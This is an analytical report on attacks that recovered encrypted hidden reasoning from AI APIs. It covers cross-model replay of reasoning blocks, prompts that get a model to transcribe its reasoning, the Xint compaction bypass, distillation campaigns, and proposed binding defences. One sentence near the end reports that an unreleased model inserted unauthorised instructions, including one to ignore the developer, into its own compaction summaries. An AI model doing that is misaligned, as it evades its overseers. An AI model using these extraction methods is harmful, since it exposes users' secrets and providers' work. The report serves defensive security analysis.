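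The MATH500 comparisons probably make the benefit look larger than it was. Zhang and colleagues report that Qwen scored 71.2 percent before they trained it and 61.0 percent after they trained it on R1's answers. Training a model to give answers without working may weaken its ability to work things out. Compared with the original Qwen, reconstructed reasoning raised the score by 4.8 percentage points, not 7.6. Llama's 16.4 percent may also partly reflect damage from the training.

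Zhang and colleagues also found that student models sometimes learned more from reconstructed reasoning than from the teacher's real reasoning. They suggest this is because real reasoning contains dead ends, while the reconstructions mostly go straight to the answer. This is evidence that dead ends are not always useful training material, at least for small student models.

Panfilov and colleagues describe trace inversion as producing only approximations, whereas their attack recovered the real text. But they don't report training a student model on that text, so their paper does not establish how much more a student would learn from it than from approximations.

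### Problems the student could hardly solve before

An average test score may not show whether a student model has become more reliable at problems it could already solve or has begun to solve problems it previously couldn't.

Panfilov and colleagues cite Javaheri and colleagues (2026) for the finding that training on reasoning can bring out correct solutions the student model was previously unlikely to produce. Javaheri and colleagues argue that defences against stealing reasoning must consider the "reasoning boundary", the limit of what a model can solve even with many attempts.

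Suppose a student model solves a certain problem once in a thousand attempts. Rewarding its correct attempts would teach it little, because it would almost never produce one. If it first learns to imitate a recovered solution, it might succeed often enough for this training to work. For a developer with plenty of computing power, a few thousand solutions to very hard problems could therefore be more useful than a much larger number of routine ones.

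This is also where real reasoning probably has the greatest advantage over reconstructed reasoning. An inversion model can fill in the algebra between two lines of a solution, but it may not be able to supply an idea that neither the summary nor the answer mentions. MATH500 is a poor test of this advantage because the original Qwen model could already solve most of its problems.

### What it costs to decode 10,000 pieces of reasoning

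Panfilov and colleagues estimate that decoding 10,000 reasoning blocks with Claude Haiku 4.5 would have cost about $720. They assume that each request uses 12,000 tokens of input and 12,000 of output, which makes 120 million tokens in each direction. Haiku 4.5 costs $1 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens:

(120 × $1) + (120 × $5) = $720

A 12,000-token block would cost 7.2 cents. Most blocks would cost less, because 12,000 tokens was the longest reasoning the models could produce in the researchers' accuracy test.

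The estimate is for one attempt per block, which is roughly what was needed for Claude. For OpenAI's models, the researchers made up to 50 attempts at a block. Fifty full-length attempts at all 10,000 blocks would cost $36,000 at Haiku's prices, though OpenAI's prices differ. A company might also lose accounts and have to replace them.

The $720 also leaves out the cost of producing the reasoning. If the source model's output cost $25 per million tokens, 120 million tokens of reasoning would cost $3,000 to produce, about four times the cost of decoding them.

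Someone who collects blocks from published logs avoids that cost, because the developers who ran the sessions have already paid for the reasoning. Panfilov's team collected 315,320 blocks, more than 30 times the number of examples Zhang and colleagues used to train a student model. Decoding all the blocks at 7.2 cents each would cost at most about $22,700, if one attempt per block were enough.

Published logs also contain the kind of work distillers seem to want. Anthropic wrote in its February announcement that the campaigns it had found targeted Claude's "agentic reasoning, tool use, and coding". An agent log contains all three, and it often shows whether the agent's program passed its tests, so a collector could keep only the successful sessions.

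But the collector can't choose the tasks, and many logs may cover similar routine programming, so a company that wants reasoning about particular hard problems still has to pay for it. The student model might also memorise passwords and names from the logs and repeat them to its own users.

### The July 2026 campaign against OpenAI

According to The Hacker News' *OpenAI Disrupts Reasoning Extraction Campaign Linked to Moonshot AI Associates* (2026), OpenAI traced the campaign back to 1 July. Activity stayed low until 24 and 25 July, when there were 16,000 suspicious requests. OpenAI then searched for similar requests and found them from more than 15,000 users.

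At the peak, the 4,000 or so users made only about four requests each over two days. A limit on requests per account would not have stopped them, and a reviewer looking at one account would have seen little to suggest a large operation.

The 16,000 figure counts attempts, so the operators may have obtained much less reasoning than it suggests. If every request had recovered one block, they would have obtained more examples in those two days than Zhang and colleagues used to train a student model.

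Campaigns to collect ordinary answers have been far larger. CyberScoop reported in July that Anthropic had accused the Chinese company Alibaba of using 25,000 fraudulent accounts for 28.8 million exchanges with Claude in six weeks, or nearly 700,000 a day. The operators of the OpenAI campaign may have valued each piece of reasoning far more than an answer, or they may have been stopped soon after a trial run.

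OpenAI, which calls the activity adversarial distillation, warned that a model trained on extracted reasoning might lack the safeguards that apply to the original model's answers. The new model could learn how to do something dangerous without learning when to refuse.

### The evidence against Moonshot

OpenAI had linked the campaign to Moonshot but told Johnson that it was withholding further details for security reasons. In February, Anthropic had at least described the kinds of evidence behind its accusations against Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax. It had compared internet addresses, request metadata and the infrastructure the accounts used. In some cases, other companies had seen the same people on their own services. Outsiders can't check either company's conclusion without the underlying records.

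Anthropic reported in February that Moonshot had moved on from collecting Claude's answers to trying to extract and reconstruct its reasoning. If that is right, Moonshot was interested in hidden reasoning at least four months before the campaign against OpenAI.

In September, Anthropic made a different accusation, that Moonshot had secretly passed some of its customers' requests to Claude, presented Claude's replies as Kimi's, and kept some of the exchanges to train its own reasoning model. The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic* describes a 154-page report on seven Chinese companies that Anthropic published on 10 September. China's internet regulator then began investigating whether Moonshot and DeepSeek had sent sensitive user data to Claude. The investigation suggests that the regulator took the accusation seriously, but does not confirm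 it.

American officials have made broader claims. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, a September 2026 advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, lists extracting reasoning among the advanced methods that such companies use. It names Moonshot and five others, and describes distillation as the core of their development strategy. The agencies also write that distillation greatly reduces the time and money needed to train a leading model, but their summary gives no figure for either.

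Johnson asked Moonshot for comment on OpenAI's accusation and reported no reply. The company had not answered CyberScoop's questions in July either. China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the American claims more generally on 9 September, saying that they lacked a factual and legal basis and that distillation was a neutral and widely used technique, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. That statement came three weeks before OpenAI's disclosure, so it does not address the July campaign. It also does not address the American companies' complaint, which is about permission, not the technique itself.

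### Testing whether Kimi K3 had learned from Claude

Panfilov and colleagues used the reasoning they had recovered to look for signs that other companies had trained on similar reasoning. They focused on Kimi K3, Moonshot's open model. Anyone who runs an open model can write the beginning of its reasoning and let the model continue from there, a technique called prefilling.

For one test, the researchers chose 30 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level problems. Half were in STEM subjects. For each question, they gave Kimi K3 the first 1 percent of Claude Opus 4.8's decoded reasoning. Kimi then wrote the rest of the reasoning and the whole answer.

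The opening could be very short, such as "This is a known" for a geometry problem about six points on a line. Kimi continued in the same conversational style, writing that this was a known competition problem and that it would work out the answer. Without the opening, Kimi wrote in clipped phrases with missing words.

The researchers then measured how closely Kimi's answers resembled Opus's by counting the single tokens and two- and three-token sequences they shared with the first 100 tokens of Opus's answer. They scored the closest answer in batches of 1, 10, 50 and 100, then averaged the four scores. The results therefore show how similar Kimi's answers could be rather than how similar they typically were.

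With the opening, Kimi's answers were closer to Opus's on 29 of the 30 questions. As a control, the researchers repeated the test on Inkling, another open model. They also had Kimi and Inkling continue from each other's reasoning to see whether any unfamiliar opening would have the same effect.

| Model tested | Source of the opening | Questions | Overlap without opening | Overlap with opening | *p* |
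|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | Opus 4.8 | STEM | 0.160 | 0.305 | 0.000017 |
| Kimi K3 | Opus 4.8 | Other | 0.203 | 0.289 | 0.0000063 |
| Inkling | Opus 4.8 | STEM | 0.205 | 0.217 | 0.074 |
| Inkling | Opus 4.8 | Other | 0.239 | 0.241 | 0.55 |
| Kimi K3 | Inkling | STEM | 0.337 | 0.359 | 0.12 |
| Kimi K3 | Inkling | Other | 0.263 | 0.272 | 0.55 |
| Inkling | Kimi K3 | STEM | 0.411 | 0.414 | 0.72 |
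| Inkling | Kimi K3 | Other | 0.306 | 0.320 | 0.033 |

Each row shows the overlap with the answer of the model that supplied the opening. The *p* value is the probability of seeing a difference at least that large if the opening had no effect. Because the researchers made eight comparisons, a *p* value had to be below 0.05 ÷ 8, or about 0.006, to count as significant. Only the two results for Kimi with an Opus opening were below that threshold, and both were well below it.

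Without the opening, Kimi wrote less like Opus than Inkling did, so simply comparing the models' ordinary answers would have given no reason to suspect Kimi. The opening appears to have switched Kimi into a style it had learned but did not normally use.

Other tests supported the same conclusion. A short piece of Opus's reasoning made the rest of Kimi's reasoning more like Opus's, and a piece from GPT-5.6 Sol made it more like Sol's. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.AI, also became more like Opus. Inkling and an older DeepSeek model showed no comparable change. Kimi and GLM were also much better than Inkling and a newer DeepSeek model at predicting passages that Opus and Sol had written.

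### Why the test cannot prove distillation

Panfilov and colleagues write that their analysis "cannot causally establish distillation". They had few problems to work with, mostly from benchmarks, and could not collect more reasoning because the providers had already stopped the attack. The decoded reasoning may differ from the original. They also ran the open models through outside services whose settings they did not fully control, and Kimi and Inkling ran on different services with different length limits.

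Even if Kimi learned Claude's style from Claude, the source need not have been stolen reasoning. Developers publish a lot of text written by Claude, and any company that gathers training data from the web will collect some of it. Moonshot could also have trained on Claude's visible answers, as Anthropic alleges it did. In either case, an opening in Claude's style might be enough to make Kimi answer in that style.

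The style of the opening may also have affected Kimi's answer. In the printed examples, Opus's reasoning is conversational, while Kimi's is clipped. An opening in ordinary sentences might make Kimi write a fuller answer, which would share more phrases with Opus's. The researchers could have tested this with openings in a similar style written by a person or an unrelated model, but none of the eight comparisons included such openings.

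The swapped openings rule out the idea that Kimi copies the style of any model whose reasoning it receives. But Kimi's answers on STEM questions already overlapped more with Inkling's (0.337) than with Opus's (0.160), so an Inkling opening may have had less room to change them.

Kimi's skill at predicting Opus's and Sol's text could also reflect general ability, since stronger models tend to predict most text better. Together, the tests make it likely that Kimi had seen a lot of text like Claude's. They provide much weaker evidence about whether that text included hidden reasoning, and none about how Moonshot might have obtained it.

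### What the dates rule out

The peak of the July campaign almost certainly came too late to help train Kimi K3. Moonshot had already announced the model by 23 July, the day before the peak, and published test results that placed it behind only Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Reasoning extracted on 24 and 25 July could have contributed only if Moonshot kept training the model after announcing it.

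The smaller number of requests from 1 July could in principle have contributed. Companies often train a model on reasoning near the end of its development, and a few thousand examples can be enough to affect its style. But Moonshot would have had about three weeks to collect the reasoning, train on it and test the result. If people linked to Moonshot did run the campaign, they were more likely gathering material for a later model.

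The campaign also targeted OpenAI's models, so it can't explain why Kimi shifted towards Claude. Anthropic's February accusation fits the dates better, because it puts Moonshot's attempts to obtain Claude's reasoning several months before Kimi K3 was announced. Any reasoning Moonshot had obtained by then probably came from older Claude models, which may have written similarly to Opus 4.8.

Just before the campaign peaked, White House official Michael Kratsios separately accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5 on a large scale, according to Chow's *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (2026). Beijing rejected this accusation too, saying that Chinese AI companies had made their progress independently, as The News International reported in *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology* (2026). When Panfilov and colleagues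 ran their tests, Fable 5 was the only Claude model whose reasoning blocks no weaker model could read. If Moonshot did copy Fable 5 that month, it probably used the model's answers or persuaded the model to reveal its own reasoning.

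## How a block can be tied to one user and one conversation

The July attacks worked because servers accepted genuine reasoning blocks without checking where they belonged. In an appendix to their paper, Panfilov and colleagues propose that each block record its account, its conversation and its position in that conversation. The appendix also covers old blocks and the training of the models. They describe no implementation or test of the proposal.

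### A user number

The simplest repair is to add a user number to the associated data, which the authentication tag also protects. The server compares this number with that of the account making the request and refuses the block if they differ. This check requires no record of earlier requests.

This would stop strangers from decoding the blocks in a published log, and attackers from planting instructions in one. It would not stop customers from extracting reasoning from their own sessions, because the number would match every time.

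The protection also depends on what counts as a user. Anthropic now checks accounts on some models, and because a company may move work between several accounts, it automatically links those under the same parent organisation. A chat service's customers all reach the model through the firm's single account, so the user number doesn't distinguish between them. A malicious customer could therefore still insert a block into a chat, as Green warned.

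A user number does not protect against a stolen key, so it does not replace the better key management that Green called for in *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning*.

### The hash chain

To stop customers from moving blocks between their own conversations, Panfilov and colleagues propose linking each block to the one before it:

τₙ₊₁ = *H*(user_id ∥ session_id ∥ *H*(τₙ ∥ salt₂) ∥ salt₁)

- *H* is a hash function, which turns data of any length into a short value. The same data always gives the same value, and in practice any change to the data gives a different one.
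- The sign ∥ means that the server joins the items end to end before hashing them.
- The user_id and session_id identify the account and the conversation.
- The number *n* counts the blocks, and τₙ is the reasoning in block *n*.
- The two salts are extra values mixed into the data. Salts normally make it harder to test guesses about hidden text by hashing them. Panfilov and colleagues do not say whether these are secret or where the server would keep them.

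The formula uses τ for two different things. The researchers define τₙ as the reasoning in a block, but the left side makes τₙ₊₁ a hash. If τ were a hash throughout, the reasoning would never enter the calculation. It is clearer to call the reasoning *R* and the hash *A*:

*A*ₙ₊₁ = *H*(user_id ∥ session_id ∥ *H*(*R*ₙ ∥ salt₂) ∥ salt₁)

The server puts *A*ₙ₊₁ in the associated data of block *n* + 1, so the block can be decrypted only if the same reasoning comes before it. This fits the researchers' description of the chain, in which each block depends on its session and the block just before it.

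### A conversation with three blocks

Suppose a customer asks for the largest prime divisor of 8,139,881, then whether 1627 is prime, then for the sum of the two factors. The model produces one block for each question. The customer's account number is 17. The server has numbered the conversation 58, and the customer's software sends that number back with every request. The formula does not cover the first block, which has no predecessor, so this example assumes the server uses a fixed starting value for it.

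The software sends all three blocks with the fourth question. The server takes the number 17 from the login, computes *A*₁ and opens block 1. That gives it *R*₁, which it needs to compute *A*₂ and open block 2. Block 2 gives it *R*₂, which it needs to open block 3. The server can therefore check the whole sequence without having stored any of it.

| What the software sends | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
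| Blocks 1, 2 and 3 in order, with a new question | Accepted | This is an ordinary continuation |
| The same blocks from another account | Refused at block 1 | The user number is different |
| Block 3 alone | Refused | The server has no *R*₂ from which to compute *A*₃ |
| Blocks 1 and 3 | Refused at block 3 | The server hashes *R*₁ where *R*₂ belongs |
| Block 1, then a block from conversation 59 | Refused at the second block | The session number is different |
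| Block 1 alone, with a new question | Accepted | The customer may be starting again from the first answer |
| Blocks 1, 2 and 3 in order, with a request to copy out the reasoning | Accepted | The chain covers what came before a block, not what comes after it |
| Blocks 1, 2 and 3 in order, with the customer's earlier questions rewritten | Accepted | The formula includes the reasoning but not the questions |

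Panfilov and colleagues concede that an attacker can replay a whole conversation in order and get a compatible model to copy out the reasoning. They argue that the chain makes the attack much harder, because the attacker needs the full session instead of a single block, and that this is enough to defeat large-scale extraction.

The chain's extra cost to an attacker depends on the length of the session. The public logs contained about 47 blocks per session. An attacker decoding such a session one block at a time would have to send each block with all its predecessors, or 1 + 2 + … + 47 = 1,128 blocks instead of 47. That is 24 times as many, but input tokens are cheap, and the attacker could ask for several blocks at once. If a company asks only one question per conversation, each session is one block and the chain adds no cost.

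The chain also adds little protection for published logs, which usually contain the whole session in order. The user number provides most of the protection there. The chain is more useful against people who move a block from one conversation into the middle of another. In the chat service, for example, a block that a malicious customer had brought from elsewhere would fail the check.

The last row of the table shows a gap in the formula. The researchers write that the chain binds each user turn as well as each reasoning block, but the formula contains no messages. In the main part of the paper, they suggest also hashing the exact prompt and the preceding conversation. This would stop attackers from rewriting the text before a block to make the model more cooperative, but they could still add a new message after the block.

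Hashing the messages would also help people who clean their logs before publishing them. If a developer replaced a password in the readable text, every later block would stop working, including any where the model had repeated the password. A thief would need the exact original text to make those blocks work again.

### Why customers change their conversations

Customers alter conversations for ordinary reasons, and Panfilov and colleagues name three uses that a strict check could break. One is branching, where a user returns to an earlier point and tries a different question. The researchers write that tying each block to the complete earlier transcript would prevent branching. That seems too strong, because the blocks before the branch still follow the same text and would fail only if the new branch had a different session number. The proposal avoids this failure by letting a branch inherit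 the chain up to the point where it splits.

Shortening a long conversation is harder to allow. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, and Anthropic's *Compaction overview* warns that a model's answers get worse as a conversation grows. Developers therefore replace the older turns with a summary and keep the recent ones word for word. The reasoning blocks in those recent turns then follow a summary that did not exist when the model wrote them. If the developer's own program wrote the summary, the blocks fail Anthropic's check on the preceding conversation.

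Customers also switch to cheaper models partway through a task, for example by having Opus plan a programming job and Haiku carry it out. This works best if Haiku can read Opus's reasoning. Panfilov and colleagues treat such a switch as another branch and do not tie the block to a model. But the route used in July stays open, because the chain would still accept Opus's blocks after a switch to Haiku in the same conversation.

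The paper also suggests that the API could refuse any block from a different model. That would close the route, but a customer who switched models would lose the earlier reasoning. A less strict rule would let stronger models read weaker models' blocks but not the reverse, as was already the case with Claude Fable 5 in July.

Refusing legitimate blocks can make a model perform worse. In an engineering post, Anthropic described a bug that removed earlier reasoning on every turn once a session had been idle for a while. Claude kept working but gradually lost track of why it had made earlier choices. Users reported that it was forgetful, repeated itself and chose odd tools.

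### Four properties and a tree of hashes

Panfilov and colleagues list four properties that a chained scheme could have:

- Reasoning ordinality means that the server can verify that one block came before another that depends on it. Blocks between them may be missing.
- Full reasoning integrity means that each block comes directly after its original predecessor, with nothing left out.
- Leak monitoring means that the provider keeps comparing published or reported text with decoded reasoning, and flags the account when it finds a word-for-word match.
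- Non-replayability means that the server never accepts the same block twice.

A customer can shorten a conversation without breaking ordinality, because removing some blocks does not change the order of the rest. Removing a block does break full integrity, and the researchers say the provider would then have to recompute every later hash. That is true if each hash includes the hash before it. If each hash includes only the previous block's reasoning, as in the example above, the provider has to recompute only the hash for the block after the gap.

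Their compromise is a Merkle tree, which combines many hashes into one. Suppose a conversation has four blocks, with hashes *h*₁ to *h*₄. The server combines them in pairs, then combines the results:

*a* = *H*(*h*₁ ∥ *h*₂)

*b* = *H*(*h*₃ ∥ *h*₄)

root = *H*(*a* ∥ *b*)

If the customer replaces the first two turns with a summary, blocks 1 and 2 disappear, but the provider can keep *a*. When blocks 3 and 4 come back, the server hashes them to get *b*, combines it with *a* and compares the result with the stored root. A match proves that both blocks belong to this conversation and that nothing is missing between them. Even in a conversation with 1,024 blocks, the server needs only ten other hashes to check one block, because each level of the tree has half as many values as the one below.

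The provider would have to store each conversation's root for this, because the root changes with every new block and the server cannot add it to blocks it has already sent. At 32 bytes each, the roots of a billion conversations would take up only 32 gigabytes, but the server would no longer be completely stateless.

A tree also cannot show that the customer's summary is honest. An attacker could remove the opening turns, write a "summary" designed to make the model reveal its reasoning, and follow it with genuine blocks in the right order. The provider can prevent this by writing the summary itself. Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) describe a feature introduced in September that does this. The server returns a signed summary, and the reasoning in the turns after it can stay valid.

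Leak monitoring has a different weakness. The provider needs a copy of the reasoning to compare with the published text, but it is not supposed to have one for customers with zero data retention.

### Accepting each block only once

The rule against accepting a block twice would break ordinary conversations. In the example with three questions, the software sends block 1 back with the second question and again with the third. A server that followed the rule literally would refuse the third request.

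Anthropic says Claude Code resends earlier turns this way, and a sample program in OpenAI's *Compaction* does the same. In a session of 47 requests that each produce one block, the software would return blocks 1,081 times. Only 46 of these would be first returns, so the rule would forbid the other 1,035.

The server would also have to remember which blocks it had accepted and share that list among all its machines. If a connection failed after the server had accepted a request, the customer could not simply send it again.

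A more practical rule would accept a block every time its own conversation continues and reject it anywhere else. The session number and the chain are already meant to do that. The literal rule could work if the provider stored the conversation, but then the provider would have little need to send out blocks.

### Blocks that already exist

Panfilov and colleagues recommend key rotation for blocks that providers issued without a user or session number. The provider would encrypt new blocks with a new key and refuse every block whose header lists the old key. Nobody could then use the API to decode the 6,708 public logs, even if they got past the other checks.

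Key rotation also makes the old blocks useless to the people they belong to. A company's agent might be halfway through a long task, waiting for a manager's approval, when the provider retires the key. The company would still have the readable record of the session, but the agent would have to continue without its earlier reasoning.

The researchers suggest a transition period with a fixed end, during which the server would accept both old and new blocks. Customers could submit archived sessions, and the provider would verify ownership before returning the same reasoning in the new format. After the deadline, the server would refuse all old blocks.

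Accepting old blocks during the transition weakens the protection that key rotation is supposed to provide, because the server may also accept them from strangers who copied them out of public logs. The researchers do not suggest how long the transition should last. A longer one would save more paused work but also give thieves more time to use the blocks they copied.

Verifying ownership could be difficult too, because the old blocks don't identify the user or the session. The provider would need other evidence, such as its records of past requests, and may have hardly any for customers with zero data retention, who had to keep the blocks themselves. OpenAI may find this easier, since the error messages from February suggest that at least some of its blocks contained an organisation's identifier.

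Panfilov and colleagues also mention revoking individual blocks, which would disturb fewer customers. A provider could search GitHub and Hugging Face for published blocks and refuse only those. A list of 32-byte hashes for all 315,320 blocks in the study would take about 10 megabytes. This approach would miss blocks in any log the provider had not found, including logs that someone had copied and deleted before the search.

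Providers can also exempt old blocks from a new check. When Anthropic introduced its account check with Claude Sonnet 5.5 in September, it said in the release notes that blocks from earlier models were not affected.

### Training models to refuse

Even if a server could perfectly check the account, the conversation and the model, it would still have to accept one kind of request. A customer can have a genuine conversation with a model, return the blocks from that conversation in the right order and ask the model to write out its reasoning. Panfilov and colleagues call this a training problem. They want providers to train models to recognise and refuse requests to transcribe hidden reasoning, however harmless the rest of the request looks, and they list this as future work.

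The training would have to cover every model that can read the blocks, including specialised ones such as the robotics model that served as Google's decoder in July. If retraining such a model costs too much, the provider can stop it from reading other models' reasoning.

Models might also refuse people who only want an answer explained, though Anthropic's experience suggests this need not happen often. In September, the company resumed charging for certain refusals, including those for attempted reasoning extraction, because it had measured few false positives in those categories. It gave no figure, and a low rate of mistaken refusals does not show how many real extraction attempts succeed.

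Refusing to copy the reasoning word for word may not be enough either, because a model could still paraphrase it or answer questions about it. The experiments with GPT-5.4 mini showed that a student model can learn from reasoning that only approximates the original.

Encryption normally protects a message from everyone except the intended reader. Here the intended reader is the model, which also takes instructions from the person who is not supposed to see the text. Panfilov and colleagues write that encrypted reasoning can never be more than "semi-hidden" unless a model can resist every attempt to make it reveal the text. They advise users never to treat a reasoning block as a safe place for confidential information.

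## What the providers changed, and what still got through

All three providers acknowledged the disclosure, and by August the July attacks no longer worked on any of their APIs. None appears to have publicly described its first repair. Most of what outsiders know about those repairs comes from the team that reported the flaw and from Xint, the security firm that bypassed OpenAI's repair.

### The first responses

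Before publishing, Panfilov and colleagues sent the providers full technical details of the attacks. They write that every provider acknowledged receiving the report, and that the researchers could not repeat the attacks afterwards. In May, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had accepted that Green had found a security problem.

In their shorter account, Panfilov and colleagues treat the quick repairs as proof that the flaw was serious. OpenAI was also shutting down the July extraction campaign at about the same time, so its quick repair may have been a response to the campaign, the researchers' report or both.

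An Anthropic spokesperson described short-term protections and said that nobody had accessed the company's keys or infrastructure. The July attack had not required access to either, so this does little to reassure people who had published logs.

OpenAI gave a similar assurance about its encryption and databases on 30 September, in its announcement about the July campaign.

Google appears to have made no public statement. The only public evidence that it fixed the flaw is that the researchers' attack stopped working on its systems. Google still instructs customers in its documentation to return encrypted signatures with their requests, so it has kept the basic design.

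### Different descriptions of the August repairs

Panfilov and colleagues write in the shorter account that the providers had "largely" dealt with the flaw by checking reasoning blocks more strictly. They give the example of a server that mixes session information into the block, so that it works only in its own conversation and with the model that produced it. That would be close to the binding the team had proposed.

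Becker describes a narrower change at OpenAI, which prevented only replay into a different model. Xint's tests in August confirmed that the July attack had stopped working, but the model that produced a block could still read it after someone changed the conversation around it.

The companies' current documentation gives different rules again:

| Source | What it covers | Where a reasoning block works |
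|---|---|---|
| Panfilov and colleagues, shorter account | Providers in general, as an example | Only in its own conversation and with the model that produced it |
| Becker | OpenAI, from August | With the model that produced it, even in an altered conversation |
| OpenAI's documentation | OpenAI's current models | In the same organisation, but not with a weaker model; from GPT-6.2, only if the earlier conversation is unchanged |
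| Anthropic's documentation | Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5, Haiku 4.5 and earlier models in those lines | With any model in this group |

The documentation supports Becker's description of OpenAI. If OpenAI's check on the earlier conversation starts with GPT-6.2, which came out in November, its August repair probably did not include that check. Anthropic's older blocks do not fit the example in the shorter account either, since Haiku 4.5 can still read reasoning from Opus 4.8.

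Panfilov and colleagues may have been describing one provider or only some models. But a reader of the shorter account could reasonably conclude that every block now worked only in its original conversation, which was apparently wrong for OpenAI's blocks.

### What outsiders can check

Anyone with an account can try the July attack and see that it fails, but finding out why is much harder. The server might reject the block or leave it out of the model's input. The decoder model might receive the reasoning and refuse to copy it, or a filter might stop the reply.

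The cause matters because these repairs are not equally strong. No jailbreak can make the weaker model reveal a block that the server never passes to it. If the provider has only added a filter, the weaker model still receives the reasoning, and an attacker needs to find only one kind of reply that the filter misses. The two cases are hard to tell apart from outside because Anthropic drops unusable blocks without returning an error.

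It is also unclear whether any provider has rotated its keys, and none appears to have announced doing so. A block's header can show which key the server used, so someone comparing old and new blocks might notice a change of key. The comparison would not show whether the server still accepted the old one.

A customer could test whether the old key was still in service by sending an old block back to the original model, in the original conversation and from the original account. If the model could still use the reasoning, the key would still be in service. A failure would not show that the key had been retired, because there might be several other explanations.

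Anthropic probably had not retired its old key by September, when it told customers that its new account check did not affect blocks from earlier models. Retiring the key would have disabled those blocks, so the company would have had good reason to warn customers. There is even less evidence about OpenAI and Google.

The assurance that nobody reached Anthropic's keys addresses the usual reason for replacing a key, that someone may have stolen it. But Panfilov and colleagues gave a different reason, that strangers already have copies of old blocks, and it still applies. People who published logs before August should assume that the providers' servers can still decrypt the blocks in them.

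### Which smaller models stayed vulnerable

On 16 August, six days after the paper came out, the security researcher Johann Rehberger published tests of OpenAI models and Claude Haiku 4.5 on the site Embrace The Red. *Encrypted LLM Reasoning Traces Can Be Recovered* (2026), a summary published the next day by the security company Security Arsenal, describes the post as a practical demonstration of recovering hidden reasoning that OpenAI and Anthropic send to customers.

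This does not necessarily contradict Panfilov and colleagues, who reported only that their own attacks had stopped working. An attacker can also try to make a model reveal its own reasoning, which a ban on moving blocks between models would not prevent.

Reasoning from a small model would be much less useful to a competitor than what the July attack recovered, but the model would matter less to someone stealing passwords. A password in a block from Haiku 4.5 is as useful to a thief as the same password in a block from Opus 4.8, provided the server accepts the block from a stranger's account.

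Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have published a list of the models still vulnerable after the August repairs, or the dates it fixed them. Xint gives the clearest end date, for one of OpenAI's large models.

### Xint's way past OpenAI's repair

OpenAI's API has a function called compaction that shortens long conversations. The model that condenses the conversation receives the decrypted reasoning, and the server then encrypts the condensed conversation and returns it to the customer.

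In August, Xint's researchers found that this package could carry the hidden reasoning and that other OpenAI models would still accept it. They recovered reasoning from GPT-5.6 Sol, then the strongest model in OpenAI's 5.6 series, at every level of reasoning effort they tried. OpenAI had restricted where customers could use reasoning blocks but had not applied the same restriction to this package.

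OpenAI confirmed the problem, fixed it on 23 October and paid Xint a $6,000 bounty. The route had stayed open for at least 53 days after Xint found it, and was still open on 30 September, when OpenAI announced that it had disrupted the July campaign. Xint disclosed the problem on 26 October.

Mascellino (2026) reported in *OpenAI Compaction Flaw Exposed AI Reasoning to Researchers* that OpenAI had not publicly described the fix. So outsiders can't tell whether the fix stopped compaction from copying reasoning, stopped other models from reading the result, or did something else.

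Xint argued that the flaw made it possible to distil OpenAI's best models on a large scale. As Mascellino pointed out, Xint did not report training a model on the reasoning it extracted. Its work shows that the text could be recovered, but not how much someone could have collected before OpenAI noticed.

Compaction had already caused OpenAI a different problem. According to Mascellino, the company reported in September that an unreleased model had, in rare cases during training, written unauthorised instructions into its own compaction summaries, including one to ignore messages from the developer. Customers can't check an encrypted compaction summary for such instructions, just as they can't check a reasoning block.

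### Anthropic's October defences

By October, Anthropic had added more checks to its newer models. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, an article by 许 for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes in detail what the company announced on 12 October.

Anthropic had first measured how much the reasoning it was protecting could help train other models. It trained student models on reasoning from Claude Opus 4.8 and tested them on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems. A student that learned from the full reasoning solved 80.4 percent of the problems, while one that learned from summaries solved 71.8 percent. The first student therefore failed on about 30 percent fewer problems.

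Panfilov and colleagues had not run this test, so the result adds evidence that was missing from the case for protecting hidden reasoning. But the comparison used the provider's summaries unaltered. A competitor could first expand them into plausible reasoning, as Zhang and colleagues did, which might narrow the difference. The 71.8 percent score also suggests that a competitor can learn a good deal without the hidden text, unless the student model was already close to that score before training.

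#### Limits on where reasoning can go

Anthropic introduced a feature called preserved thinking for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5. If a user with an API account created after 31 August 2026 edits part of a conversation, Claude will not use the reasoning that followed that part.

The stricter rule exempts accounts opened before September, which is an obvious gap. Anthropic probably chose a cut-off date because many existing programs edit conversations. The exemption may matter less to distillers than to ordinary customers, because distillers lose accounts to bans and have to keep opening new ones, which the rule covers. Older accounts could therefore become more valuable to them.

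Anthropic also stopped older models from reading newer models' reasoning, and restricted reasoning from Claude Sonnet 5.5 to the organisation that made the original request. These changes would have blocked much of the July attack on the models they cover, but they do not apply to Opus 4.8 and Haiku 4.5, the pair in the researchers' main example.

#### Detecting attempts

Anthropic's other main defence is a two-stage classifier designed to recognise and block attempts to extract reasoning. 许 reports that it runs on Anthropic's main commercial models, such as Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5, Opus 5.5, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, and that it has already stopped several new kinds of attack.

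Haiku 4.5 is not among the models that 许 names, and neither is Haiku 5.5, which Anthropic released in October. Either the list is incomplete or the July attack on Haiku 4.5 was stopped by something Anthropic has not described, perhaps one of the short-term protections its spokesperson mentioned.

According to Anthropic, the classifier has a false-positive rate below 0.1 percent, which means that it wrongly blocks fewer than one legitimate request in a thousand. That is low for a chat, but an agent may make dozens of requests during one task. If the rate were exactly 0.1 percent for each request and mistakes were independent, the chance of at least one wrongful block in a session of 47 requests would be:

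1 − 0.999⁴⁷ ≈ 0.046

That is nearly one session in twenty. The real figure is probably lower, because the rate is below 0.1 percent and mistakes are likely to cluster in unusual work, such as research on how models reason.

#### Making repeated attempts expensive

Accounts that keep trying to extract reasoning now get stricter usage limits. On 24 September, Anthropic resumed charging for blocked requests, but only where a safeguard's false-positive rate is below 0.1 percent. An attacker who tries many wordings therefore pays for failed attempts as well as successful ones, and a legitimate customer also pays when the classifier blocks a request by mistake.

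Anthropic has banned tens of thousands of accounts for distillation, some less than two hours after they began. Quick bans work best against accounts that send many requests. They would have done less to stop an operation like the July campaign against OpenAI, which spread its requests thinly over thousands of accounts.

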